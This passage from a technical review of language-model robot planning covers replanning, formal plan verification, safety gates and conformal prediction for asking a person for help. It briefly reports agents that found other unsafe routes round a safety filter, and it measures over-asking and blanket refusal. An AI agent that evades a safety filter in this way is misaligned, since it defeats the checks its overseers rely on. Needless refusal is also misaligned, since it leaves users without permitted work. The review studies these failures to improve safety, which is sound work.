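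They give the single-query version a recovery rate of zero "by construction", because their definition of recovery requires a later block and that version has only one. The zero therefore doesn't show that a single function could never retry a grasp.

The logs also seem incomplete. They cover 81 episodes with replanning, including the 57 from the main comparison, although the test with reworded instructions should have produced 120 more. The recovery rate could differ in the missing runs.

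Recovery took a median of three replans, about 150 steps or nearly a third of the episode, and after lifting the object the robot still had to place it in the time left. In the other 40 episodes, the robot never got hold of the object. Some attempts pushed the object out of place, which made the next attempt harder.

Each replan took a median of 18.8 seconds and a mean of 25.9. An average episode had about nine replans, which together took nearly four minutes. A simulator can pause during replanning. Li and colleagues note that a real robot can pause only if it can hold a safe position and the task allows the delay. A can rolling off the table, for example, would fall before a typical replan finished.

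The team tested only two intervals, 50 steps and the whole episode. A shorter interval might catch misses sooner, but it would add waiting, and the tabletop results showed that frequent replanning can also damage a good plan.

### Finishing the code before the task

The model can instead revise its code between attempts. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite*, Kumar (2026) runs one controller for a whole episode. The model then receives images and a record of the result, and writes a new controller for the next attempt. The system succeeded 100% of the time on two simulated tasks and 91% on a third. Kumar does not query the model during an episode because its answers are slow and vary from one query to the next, while motor control needs fast, regular timing.

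Several newer systems finish the program in advance and then freeze it. In Li and colleagues' ACE-CaP-0, Claude Opus 5.5 developed programs on two real arms, with people resetting the scene up to ten times per task. The frozen programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials across eight tasks without further help from the model. In a simulated system called RAX, the time spent generating actions for one task fell from 17 minutes in the first successful attempt to about six seconds with the finished program.

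This approach removes the wait and lets engineers test the exact code the robot will use. But it needs practice attempts that can fail without harm, and the frozen program cannot call a model when something happens that it cannot handle. VLCP can respond to such an event, but it then runs code that nobody has tested.

### Why generated code is hard to check in advance

Software can check a list of named actions one step at a time, as VAL does for Blocksworld. GPT-5.5's function has no such list. Its command at step 30 depends on the measurements at step 30, which depend on how the arm, the fingers and the pudding moved during the previous 29 steps. To find out whether the hand will hit the basket, a checker would need an accurate model of contact and friction and would have to consider every possible starting position. The function can also store information between calls, so the same measurements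 may produce different commands. It could also contain a loop that never ends, and no test can detect this in every program.

Checking that the code is valid Python is easy but reveals little about what the robot will do. All 778 control functions in VLCP's logs compiled, including those from the failed episodes.

VLCP also lacks the fruit-sorting robot's collision check, because VLCP's function sends joint targets straight to the motor controller. The success rate doesn't show how often this caused harm, because the test checks only whether the task ends in the required state, so an arm that knocked over a bottle on its way to the basket could still pass.

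Kumar acknowledges that generated controllers may be unsafe. His system compiles them in an isolated environment, limits the size of each command and can return to the last controller that worked. Limiting each command still allows large movements over many steps. If each joint may turn by at most 0.05 radians per step, it can turn by 2.5 radians, or about 143 degrees, in a block of 50 steps.

Stronger checks are possible if the program consists of named operations. *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024) converts such a program into an automaton, a map of its possible states and the transitions between them. Every function call has to correspond to a true-or-false statement, such as "the gripper is closed". If the sensors report on ten such statements, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible combinations, and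 the checker covers all of them, occurring in any order. A program that passes will obey the rules whatever the sensors report, provided that the statements describe the robot correctly. The conversion handles only certain program structures, and it doesn't establish whether 11.8 cm is the right height for a grasp.

*An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees* (2025) describes a similar restriction. The model must write in a small language of robot skills, and a compiler checks each program and returns any errors for correction before the robot moves. Both methods make a program easier to check by making it more like a list of named actions, but they also prevent the model from rewriting the motion inside each action, which is how VLCP corrected its missed grasps.

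## Checking plans against formal rules before the robot moves

Software can check a plan made of named actions before the arm moves, when correcting a mistake takes only another query to the model. The tabletop tests had no such check for the ordering rules.

### One packing rule in temporal logic

The first rule of CUBE-EASY, the box-packing task, is that the blue box must go into the basket after the red and brown boxes. In temporal logic, a formal language for rules about order and time, this becomes

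$$\neg\,\text{blue}\;\;\mathsf{U}\;\;(\text{red}\wedge\text{brown}).$$

Each colour stands for the statement that the box of that colour is in the basket. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and U means "until". The blue box must therefore stay out of the basket until the red and brown boxes are both in it.

Suppose the VLM plans to pack the boxes in the order cyan, red, green, blue, brown, grey, black. The checker starts with an empty basket and updates its facts after each "place" action:

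| Action | In the basket afterwards | Blue-box rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2: place(cyan) | Cyan | Waiting for red and brown |
| 4: place(red) | Cyan, red | Waiting for brown |
| 6: place(green) | Cyan, red, green | Waiting for brown |
| 8: place(blue) | Cyan, red, green, blue | Broken |

The checker stops at action 8. The first eight actions are a counterexample, a sequence that breaks the rule. Software can turn this counterexample into a message for the model: "Action 8, place(blue), breaks rule 1 because the brown box is not in the basket."

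The model might respond by moving blue one place later, directly after brown. That would satisfy the first rule but break the rule that grey must go in right before or right after brown. The checker therefore has to test every revised plan against all six rules. Moving blue directly after grey gives cyan, red, green, brown, grey, blue, black, which passes all six.

Such a checker could have caught many of the ordering errors that replanning left uncorrected. In the three tasks whose rules name every object, 95 of the 450 first plans in Wang and colleagues' tests broke at least one rule, and correctly written formulas would have exposed all 95. The models might still have failed to repair some of those plans, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. The fruit-salad task is harder to check, because a checker can't apply the user's dislike of sour fruit until someone records that the lemon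 is sour.

### The safety chip

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, used temporal logic to monitor a robot that follows a language model's instructions. The user states the constraints in ordinary language, and a translator turns each one into a formula. The software joins the formulas with "and" and converts the result into an automaton. For the blue-box rule alone, the automaton would need only three states: waiting, satisfied and broken. The monitor tracks the current state and removes any proposed action that would lead to a broken state. It can then prompt the model for a different action.

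One robot demonstration applied ten constraints to the instruction "deliver the book to the bookshelf". The prompt contained a sample plan that began with walking to the bedside table to fetch the book. But one constraint forbade going to the bedside table before the bookshelf, so a model that copied the sample would break that constraint with its first action.

Another constraint requires the robot to go to the television at some point after it puts the book on the bookshelf. No single action can break this rule, since the robot might still go there later. The monitor can therefore detect a violation only when the model declares the task finished. It can block a forbidden action immediately, but it cannot make the model propose a required one.

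### Letting a classical planner do the search

With a checker, the language model still has to search for a valid plan, even though a program could try all 5,040 packing orders of the seven boxes almost instantly. Alternatively, the model can translate the problem for a classical planner, which then does the search.

A classical planner that uses PDDL needs two files. The domain file defines the predicates, which are the kinds of fact that can be true, and the actions with their preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. In LLM+P (2023), Liu, Jiang and colleagues had a language model write the problem file from a description in words. A classical planner then solved the problem using a domain file prepared in advance.

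Shirai, Beltran-Hernandez and colleagues extended the translation to images in *Vision-Language Interpreter for Robot Task Planning* (2023). Their system, ViLaIn, writes the PDDL problem file from an instruction and a view of the scene. *Grounded Vision-Language Interpreter for Long-Horizon Bimanual Task and Motion Planning* (2025) adds motion planning for a two-armed robot. This version, ViLaIn-TAMP, finds a complete sequence of symbolic actions, then looks for collision-free motions to carry them out. If planning fails, the model receives the reason and revises the problem file, and the planner solves the new version. A blocked path can therefore change the order of the actions as well as where one object is placed.

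In these systems, a person still has to write the domain file. Errors in it are especially damaging because every problem in the domain uses it.

### VLMFP: using one model to check another

*Simulation to Rules* (Hao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) presents VLMFP, a system developed at MIT that uses two VLMs to generate both PDDL files automatically. The first, Qwen2-VL-7B, is a small model that the team trained on 430,000 simulated action sequences to describe a picture and predict the outcome of a sequence of actions. The second, OpenAI's GPT-4o, is a large general model that can write PDDL but is worse at reading positions from a picture.

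Take FrozenLake, a game in which the player crosses a grid without stepping into holes in the ice. VLMFP receives a picture of the grid and the rules in words, and then works as follows:

1. The small model describes the positions in the picture, and GPT-4o writes the two PDDL files.
2. Software checks that the files are valid and fit together. If the problem file mentions holes and the domain file never defines them, GPT-4o has to write the files again.
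3. The system generates random action sequences and compares what happens under the PDDL rules with what the small model predicts.
4. GPT-4o receives a description of any mismatch and revises the files. The system repeats the checks until the two agree and a classical planner finds a plan.

A mismatch might be that the PDDL rules let the player move right into a cell where the small model sees a hole. Hao and colleagues measure the agreement in both directions:

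$$\text{score} = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{a}+\dfrac{1}{b}}.$$

Here $a$ is the share of sequences possible in the small model's simulation that are also possible under the PDDL rules, and $b$ is the share of sequences possible under the rules that are also possible in the simulation. If the rules omit the holes, they still allow every sequence that the simulation allows, so $a$ is 1. But if only half of the sequences that the rules allow are possible in the simulation, $b$ is 0.5 and the score drops to 0.67. Rules that are too strict reduce $a$ instead.

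The team tested VLMFP on six grid games. For each game, VLMFP produced PDDL files from one puzzle and reused the domain file for 100 new puzzles. The team repeated this process from 15 different starting puzzles. The table gives success rates in per cent. The first three columns of results are for pictures in a style that the small model saw in training.

| Game | GPT-5 writes the plan | GPT-4o writes PDDL once | VLMFP | VLMFP, new visual style |
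|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 36.0 | 88.1 | 95.2 | 81.1 |
| Maze | 14.0 | 87.5 | 88.7 | 82.8 |
| Sokoban | 14.0 | 0.0 | 55.8 | 25.1 |
| Package | 2.0 | 0.0 | 75.2 | 53.4 |
| Printer | 10.0 | 7.2 | 58.7 | 61.0 |
| Overcooked | 0.0 | 1.1 | 46.2 | 21.3 |
| Mean | 12.7 | 30.7 | 70.0 | 54.1 |

The gap between GPT-5 and VLMFP overstates the value of formal planning, because VLMFP's small model was trained on these six games and GPT-5 had to interpret the pictures unaided. The middle column is a fairer comparison, since GPT-4o also received the small model's descriptions. Checking and revising the files raised the mean from 30.7% to 70.0%, and nearly all of the gain came from the four more complex games.

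Much of that gain may come from revision itself. When the team removed the feedback about mismatches but kept the revision step, the mean was still 61.1%. The 1,500 trials per game also rely on only 15 domain files, so an error in one file can spoil all 100 puzzles that use it.

The small model predicted the outcome of an action sequence correctly in only 85.5% of cases on average and in 75.2% for Sokoban. Two models can also agree on a wrong rule, in which case the classical planner will find a plan that is correct under that rule but not necessarily in the actual game. In a further test, the team added a rule to FrozenLake that sometimes made the player skip the next move. A version of the small model trained on other rule changes explained the new rule correctly in 71.1% of cases but never applied it correctly in its simulation.

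VLMFP also handled two simulated 3D tasks, succeeding in 92.4% of trials for block assembly and 80.3% for cooperation between several robots. With unfamiliar appearances, the rates were 85.9% and 73.6%. Each task required another 100,000 training examples for the small model, so the method requires building a simulator to train on instead of writing a domain file.

### SafeGate: checking the request as well as the plan

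A plan can satisfy every rule even when the robot should have refused or questioned the request. For example, a user might ask a robot to take hot coffee to "my daughter", who could be three years old or thirty. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) argue that monitors such as the safety chip do not first judge whether the robot should accept the request. Their system, SafeGate, has six stages.

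The first is a hazard analysis by a language model. The model analyzes the command alone, then adds the scene, and finally adds information about the person. At each level, it checks for four types of hazard, adapted from international safety standards: physical, psychological, operational (the task exceeds the robot's abilities) and consequential (the result is dangerous later, such as a box left on the stairs). It also lists missing information, which in the coffee example should include the daughter's age.

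In the second stage, SafeGate matches each hazard to a template in a library written by people. A template contains formal conditions that prevent the hazard. The third stage is the gate, an ordinary program that applies these rules in order and stops at the first that fits:

1. If a severe hazard cannot be prevented, reject the command.
2. If it is unclear whether a severe hazard can be prevented, ask the user.
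3. If a hazard has no template, wait until someone adds one.
4. If critical information is missing, ask for it.
5. If the model is unsure whether it has correctly identified a critical hazard, ask the user.
6. Otherwise, authorise the command.

The fourth stage combines the matching templates into a contract for the authorised task. A contract contains invariants, guards and abort conditions. Invariants must hold throughout the task. For the coffee, one might require the cup to stay closed while the robot moves. Guards must hold before particular actions, so one might require the daughter to be seated before the robot hands over the coffee. Abort conditions stop the robot, and one might do so if a child comes within half a metre.

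After a planner writes a plan, the fifth stage simulates it symbolically and checks every step against the contract. This works like VAL's check of a Blocksworld plan, with extra facts such as whether an object is hot and how far away people are. If the planner cannot repair a faulty plan within a set number of attempts, SafeGate rejects the task. The sixth stage repeats the checks before and after each action during execution. After any violation, it halts the robot and blocks all further actions in the task.

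The benchmark evaluation covers only the first three stages. Obi and colleagues describe 230 commands, although their published figures add up to 229 (83 safe, 100 unsafe and 46 ambiguous). They compared SafeGate with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each prompted to make the same decision directly, and with two earlier systems that check for constraint violations, SELP and RoboGuard. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used GPT-4o as their language model.

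| System | Safe commands authorised (of 83) | Unsafe commands authorised (of 100) | Ambiguous commands deferred (of 46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 77 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-4o alone | 43 | 0 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 10 | 0 | 33 |
| SELP | 71 | 26 | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 62 | 39 | Cannot defer |

SafeGate blocked six safe commands, rejecting two and deferring four. It admitted none of the 100 unsafe ones, though its true rate of admitting unsafe commands could still be as high as about 3% at the 95% confidence level. SELP admitted many unsafe commands, which is less surprising given that its design assumes the request itself is safe.

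SafeGate did less well on ambiguous commands, for which the benchmark defines the right response as asking for more information. It deferred only 13 of the 46 and decided the other 33 without asking, whereas GPT-4o on its own deferred 42. Obi and colleagues interpret this as SafeGate resolving some ambiguities through structured reasoning, but they do not report how many of the 33 it authorised. If it authorised the coffee request, the robot might set off without knowing the daughter's age.

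The gate always gives the same decision for the same hazard report, which makes its decisions easy to audit. But a language model writes the report, and if it misses a hazard, none of the first five rules applies to that hazard and the sixth authorises the command. The team also wrote the initial template library itself, so results could be worse for commands that involve hazards the team did not anticipate.

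In a second test, SafeGate blocked all 30 commands in a household simulator. Every command was hazardous, so a system that refused everything would have scored the same. The team tried the contracts and the runtime monitor on a real robot but reported only qualitative results, so the last three stages have no measured error rate.

### Generating plans and verifying them

In 2024, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues proposed LLM-Modulo, in which a language model generates candidate plans and sound verifiers decide which to accept. A sound verifier never accepts a plan that breaks the rules it checks, so a poor language model may slow planning down but won't lead to an invalid plan being accepted.

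Even with a sound verifier, the model may never find a valid plan. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an extreme case with agents that carry out transactions through software tools. A filter blocked 94% of their unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The result comes from one study in which the filter judged individual actions, so it may not apply to a verifier that checks whole plans.

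The verifier's judgements can also serve as training data, so that the model writes better plans from the start. Two related projects, *SafeGen-LLM* and Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SLoSa*, did this with small open models. Both used Blocksworld and three other planning domains with added safety rules. In one domain, for example, a worker must tighten the first nut before the second:

$$\texttt{(sometime-before (tightened nut2) (tightened nut1))}$$

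This is PDDL3, an extension of PDDL for rules about the whole course of a plan. The blue-box rule would take two such lines, one for red and one for brown.

In both projects, the models first learned from plans that a verifier had accepted. They then wrote several plans for each problem and were trained further on the verifier's scores. Successful plans scored highest and unreadable ones lowest. *SafeGen-LLM* scored plans that broke a safety rule lower than plans with an impossible action, while *SLoSa* scored them higher.

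Xu and colleagues kept a training problem only if its safety rule forbade the obvious plan but allowed another valid one. A model trained on ordinary plans without safety rules solved 3.5% of the test problems, and 80% of its plans that reached the goal broke a rule. After training on the same number of selected problems, it solved 59%, and 0.8% of its plans that reached the goal broke a rule.

Practice with the verifier raised the success rates further, to 70.5–76% for the three models in *SLoSa*. In *SafeGen-LLM*, the larger of the two models trained on all four domains solved 88–100% of the problems in each domain. Xu and colleagues also tested two large commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, without extra training, and they solved 26.5% and 31% of the problems. However, the test required all models to answer without written reasoning, and frontier models do much better on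 planning problems when they can reason first.

The verifier checks each plan for impossible actions before it checks the safety rules, and it stops at the first error. It found an impossible action in 73% of GPT-5.6 Sol's plans, so it never checked those plans against the safety rules. The model's low rate of safety violations (0.5% of cases) therefore doesn't show that it planned safely.

Training changes how often a model makes mistakes but cannot guarantee that its next plan is valid, so a robot still needs the verifier. The verifier also works better with a trained model. *SafeGen-LLM* combined its models with SafePilot, a system that sends the errors found by the verifier back to the model and prompts it for a new plan. With this system, an untrained model solved 25% of the problems and none in two of the four domains. The trained version solved 97.5% and needed 1.16 attempts on average.

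Repeated attempts added little in *SLoSa*. One trained model solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, three attempts would solve

$$1-(1-0.74)^3 \approx 98\% .$$

With the verifier's feedback and up to three attempts, the model solved 77.5% of the problems. It never solved most of the problems it failed on the first attempt, even after receiving the reason for the failure.

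### What the guarantee covers

A sound verifier guarantees that any plan it accepts satisfies the written rules in a model made up of the starting facts and the listed effects of each action. Kim and colleagues separate such formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence, such as SafeGate's zero wrong admissions in 100 cases. The formal guarantee is stronger, but it does not apply if the rules or the model don't match the real situation.

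A rule may be wrong because of a translation error. CUBE-EASY forbids placing the black and cyan boxes consecutively, and since cyan must come before black, a translator might write

$$\mathsf{G}\,\bigl(\text{place cyan} \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,\neg\,\text{place black}\bigr),$$

where G means "always" and X means "at the next action". This looks right, but the robot has to pick up the black box before it can place it. The action after "place cyan" is therefore "pick black", and the formula accepts a plan that puts black in straight after cyan. The formula is valid temporal logic, so a syntax check would not reveal the problem. Testing it on a few plans known to be good or bad would.

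Such errors may be common. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL had the right meaning. They rate the evidence for seven of their nine main claims at the lowest level of certainty, so other benchmarks could give very different figures.

The model may also leave out a fact that matters. If the PDDL files have no predicate for weight, the verifier will accept a plan that puts a full can on top of a strawberry. Adding predicates helps only with hazards somebody has thought of, and each new predicate needs a sensor or a person to supply its value.

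Even a complete model can start from outdated facts. Suppose the camera records the brown box in the basket and someone then takes it out. The verifier will approve a plan that places the blue box next, because its list of facts still satisfies the rule. A monitor that takes a new picture before every action could detect the change if it identifies the boxes correctly.

Finally, the robot may fail to carry out a valid plan. Xu and colleagues tested this with a desktop robot arm. A VLM translated pictures of the starting and target arrangements of blocks into PDDL, one of two trained models wrote the plan, and the robot moved only if the verifier accepted it. In 60 trials, 30 with each model, the verifier accepted 36 plans, and the robot completed 27. In the other nine, it placed a block too inaccurately for the stack to hold, or the stack grew beyond the arm's reach. An engineer could add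 a height limit to the PDDL files to rule out stacks beyond the arm's reach, but fixing the inaccurate placements would require a better arm or a controller that measures and corrects the arm's position.

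## Asking a person for help at a chosen error rate

A formal checker can reject a plan that breaks a written rule, but only the user can say which of two bowls they meant. If the robot never asks, it will sometimes put the wrong bowl in the microwave, but if it asks before every action, it saves the user no work. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) presents KnowNo, a system in which the operator chooses how often the robot may fail and a calculation determines when it has to ask. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers containing a correct one with a chosen probability.

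### From five options to one action

Suppose a metal bowl and a plastic bowl stand on the counter, and the user says "place the bowl in the microwave". KnowNo works as follows:

1. A language model receives a list of the objects in view, the instruction and a few examples from other scenes. It writes four different next steps, such as putting the plastic bowl in the microwave.
2. Software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the five.
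3. The model receives the options, labelled A to E, and must answer with a single letter. The software reads the probability that the model assigns to each letter.
4. Every option whose probability reaches a fixed threshold goes into the prediction set.
5. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. If it contains several, the robot presents them to a person, who picks the right one or stops the robot if none is right.

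A model's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for the successive fragments, so long options tend to score lower than short ones. Scoring only each option's letter avoids this problem. In a test with vague numbers such as "a few blocks", where the options varied most in length, scoring whole sentences made the robot ask for help every time, and scoring letters reduced this to 79% of the time.

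### Setting the threshold

The threshold comes from calibration scenarios, which are example scenes and instructions for which a person has marked the correct option. Each scenario gets a score,

$$s_i = 1 - p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct option in scenario $i$. A high score means that the model rated the correct option as unlikely. With $N$ scenarios and a permitted error rate of $\epsilon$, the threshold $\hat q$ is the $k$th smallest score, where

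$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. For a new scenario, the prediction set $C$ contains every option to which the model gives a probability of at least $1-\hat q$. The coverage guarantee is then

$$P(\text{correct option} \in C) \ge 1-\epsilon .$$

With 400 calibration scenarios and a permitted error rate of 15%, $401 \times 0.85 = 340.85$, so the threshold is the 341st smallest score. If that score is 0.80, an option needs a probability of at least 0.20 to enter the set. If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.30 to the metal one, both enter and the robot asks for help. If it gives 0.85 to the plastic bowl, the other options share the remaining 0.15, so none of them enters and the robot acts without asking.

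The proof is a counting argument. If the new scenario and the 400 calibration scenarios come independently from the same source, the new scenario's unknown score is equally likely to take any rank among the 401 scores. It therefore has a $341/401$ chance, just over 85%, of being among the 341 smallest, in which case the prediction set contains the correct option.

This 85% is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might collect, but an engineer normally collects one and keeps it. Across sets of 400, the true coverage varies around 85% according to a Beta(341, 60) distribution, so about one set in a hundred would give 81% or less. Ren and colleagues therefore used a stricter threshold, chosen so that 99 out of 100 calibration sets reach the target. By their formula, this is the 357th smallest score in the example. The stricter threshold lets more options into the prediction set,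 so the robot asks for help more often.

### Why the model's confidence need not be accurate

The counting argument uses only the ranking of the model's probabilities over the calibration scenarios, so it holds however the model works and even if those probabilities are inaccurate. Engineers can apply it to a commercial model without seeing its parameters, as long as the provider returns the probability of each letter.

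If a model assigned its probabilities at random, each of the five options would pass the threshold 85% of the time, so the set would contain the correct option as often as the guarantee requires. But the set would contain 4.25 options on average, and the robot would ask for help almost every time. A good model concentrates its probability on the correct option, which makes the sets smaller without changing the guarantee.

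If a model returns only text, an engineer could query it repeatedly and count how often it chooses each letter. Ren and colleagues used such counts in an uncalibrated comparison method, with 20 prompts that contained different examples. In some scenarios, the model never chose the correct option. That option then scored zero, so asking for help more often could not raise the success rate past a certain point.

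### One threshold for a whole plan

If each step of a three-step task had an independent 85% guarantee, the chance of getting all three right could be as low as $0.85^3$, or 61%. But the steps aren't independent, because the scene at the second step depends on the robot's first action.

KnowNo avoids both problems by treating a whole task as one calibration example. The task's score is one minus the lowest probability that the model gave to a correct action at any step. If the model gave the correct actions in a three-step task probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$. KnowNo sets the threshold from these task scores in the usual way, and the robot applies it at every step.

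This works because the lowest of several numbers reaches a threshold exactly when all of them do. If the task's score is within the limit, the correct action is in the prediction set at every step, and the robot finds it alone or with a person's help. The 85% rate then applies to the whole plan. Since the robot needs only the current step's probabilities, it can build each set during the task.

### KnowNo's success and help rates

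KnowNo's simplest tests used a simulator with coloured blocks and bowls. With a target of 85%, the robot asked for help in 18% of cases when the instructions used unusual names, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, and in 69% when they left the direction open, as in "next to the green bowl". Across these tests, KnowNo stayed closer to the target than five comparison methods, including one that asked the model directly whether it was certain.

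Three experiments used real robots. In the first, an arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's tastes, which the prompt only partly described. In the second, a mobile robot in an office kitchen followed instructions such as the one about the bowl. In the third, a pair of arms followed ambiguous instructions in ten trials, where it might be unclear, for example, which arm to use. The robot asked for help in nine of the ten trials and succeeded in nine. The table covers the food-sorting and kitchen experiments. Most runs used PaLM-2L, a Google model from 2023.

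| Test | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Food sorting, never asking | None | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asking | None | 62% | 51% | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo with GPT-3.5 | 85% | 87% | Not run on the robot | 86% of tasks |

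The plans met their targets, but the robot often asked for help. In the kitchen tasks, the model's top-ranked option was right 62% of the time. Asking only when that option was wrong would have reached 87% with help in a quarter of the tasks, but KnowNo asked in two thirds. Some of the extra questions were still reasonable, because the instruction was ambiguous and the top-ranked option was counted as correct only through a lucky guess.

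A simpler method adds options, most probable first, until their combined probability reaches a chosen level. To produce the same share of correct kitchen plans as the calibrated method, it had to ask for help in 81% of the tasks. The calibrated method, using the same model, asked in 67%.

GPT-3.5, a worse model, still met the same target. It favoured the letters D and E over A and B whatever the options were, and the calibration compensated with larger sets and more questions. The success rate of such a system means little without its help rate, since a robot that always asks a reliable person would also succeed.

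The kitchen robot completed 76% of its tasks, below the 85% target. The guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes that the robot can carry it out, but the robot's actions worked about 86% of the time. Multiplying 0.87 by 0.86 gives 75%, which accounts for the gap.

### Questions that a symbolic planner can answer

A language model has many chances to be uncertain during a long mission. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Temporal Logic Planning using Large Language Models*, reduced the number of questions to the user by leaving fewer decisions to the model. In their system, HERACLEs, the user writes the order of the sub-tasks in temporal logic and describes each sub-task in ordinary language. A symbolic planner chooses the next sub-task, and the language model chooses the actions for it.

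Suppose the mission is to deliver a pen, but only after delivering either a drink or an apple. The planner first chooses the drink. If the model's prediction set contains two actions because it is unclear which drink to fetch, HERACLEs first requests another sub-task from the planner. The planner switches to the apple, which the model can handle without help. HERACLEs asks a person for help only if no other sub-task would advance the mission.

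Wang, Tong and colleagues proved a guarantee like KnowNo's for the whole mission. It assumes that the symbolic planner finds a valid order whenever one exists, that the robot carries out every action without error, and that people answer correctly. They tested the guarantee on 111 simulated missions, repeating the test 100 times with new calibration data, and gave KnowNo the same missions in ordinary language.

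| Model | Target | HERACLEs success | HERACLEs help rate | KnowNo help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-13b | 90% | 93.3% | 9% | 81% |
| Llama 3-8b | 90% | 91% | 20% | 67% |
| Llama 2-13b | 95% | 97.2% | 12% | 87% |
| Llama 3-8b | 95% | 98.1% | 24% | 71% |

All four success rates exceed their targets, as the theorem predicts. Without help, the two models completed 81.3% and 89.7% of the missions. At the 90% target, Llama 2-13b gained 12 points with a help rate of 9%. If 9% were the share of missions with a question, help alone could have added at most 9 points, so it is probably a share of individual decisions.

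Most of the reduction in help requests comes from dividing up the mission. In a further test, the team wrote the same four-object delivery mission in four equivalent ways. With four separate sub-tasks, Llama 2-13b needed help at a rate of 10%. The rate rose to 35% when two deliveries were merged into a single sub-task, to 50% with three merged, and to 85% with all four. In the last version, the planner had nothing left to divide, and HERACLEs worked essentially like KnowNo. To get the lower help rate, the user has to write a more detailed formula.

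### A team of robots

With several robots, the number of possible joint actions soon becomes unmanageable. If each of 15 robots can choose among 28 actions, there are $28^{15}$ combinations, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) introduces S-ATLAS, in which the robots choose in turn. Each robot's model receives the actions the others have already chosen and scores only that robot's 28 options, so one round for 15 robots takes 420 scores.

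The guarantee covers the whole team because each calibration example is a complete mission, scored using the lowest probability the model gave to a correct action by any robot at any step. Over 110 simulated missions with 1 to 15 robots, GPT-3.5 succeeded in 94.59% when the target was 90% and in 96.57% when it was 95%. The robots needed help with 4.4% of their decisions at the lower target and 8.1% at the higher one. With Llama 2-7b, a much weaker model, they needed help with 25% and 40%.

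When a robot is uncertain, S-ATLAS can also have the team choose again in a different order before asking a person for help. In a test, this removed the uncertainty in two of five cases. The success rates above come from runs without this step. Repeating the choice until the model seems certain could favour orders in which it is confidently wrong, so the success rate with this step needs to be tested separately.

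### Fewer needless questions

Success and help rates don't show whether the robot asks at the right moments. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) added measures for this. The over-ask rate is how often the robot asks for help when the instruction is clear. The over-step rate is how often it chooses wrongly when it is certain.

Their method gives the model worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty. A person marks the valid options in each of 400 examples, and the model explains why they are valid. For a new instruction, software adds the three most similar examples to the prompt, and the model reasons about the options before it answers. An engineer can then apply conformal prediction to the resulting probabilities or let the model list the valid options directly.

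Liang and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo on 200 kitchen instructions, many of which involved a safety problem such as metal in a microwave. The two methods that used conformal prediction had a target of 85%.

| Measure | KnowNo | Introspective planning with conformal prediction | Introspective planning, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's choice in the set | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Asked for help | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
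| Over-ask rate | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Over-step rate | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Certain about an unsafe action | 1.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Having the model reason first cut the share of clear instructions that drew a needless question from about half to about one in sixteen, while the success rate stayed near its target. Its probabilities then separated good options from bad ones more sharply, so calibration could set a stricter threshold for including an option in the prediction set. The number of unsafe actions differed by one or two cases out of 200, which could be chance.

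The direct answers did best on most of these measures, although they come with no conformal guarantee. Liang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between guarantees and caution. However, testing can make up for some of the lost assurance. A success rate of 96.5% in 200 trials gives a 95% confidence interval of about 93% to 98%, which relies on much the same assumption as conformal prediction, that future instructions resemble the tested ones. The advantage of conformal prediction is that the operator can choose the error rate in advance and change it without rewriting the prompt.

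All these results come from models released in 2024 or earlier. The proofs also apply to newer models, but the help rates don't, because they vary by model. At the 95% target, HERACLEs had a help rate of 2.6% with GPT-3.5, compared with 12% and 24% with the two Llama models.

### An average over scenarios

The 85% applies to the whole mix of scenarios, not to each kind. Suppose 70% of the instructions are clear and 30% are ambiguous. A robot that succeeds on 95% of the clear ones and 62% of the ambiguous ones reaches 85% overall. A user who gives only ambiguous instructions would see it fail more than a third of the time.

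The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the occasions when the robot acts without asking. In Liang and colleagues' test, KnowNo's overall success rate was almost exactly on target, but the robot was wrong in 35% of the cases where it was certain. That error rate matters more than the overall success rate to someone who relies on the robot to ask when in doubt.

One of KnowNo's kitchen examples shows how such errors can arise. The user asked the robot to put the soda in the drawer, but there were two sodas and two drawers. KnowNo's set contained only one option, the Coke in the top drawer, so the robot didn't ask which the user meant. The user happened to want that option, and the trial counted as a success. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice to the model's bias towards top drawers. If the user had wanted the middle drawer, the robot would still have used the top one without asking.

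### Scenes unlike the calibration scenes

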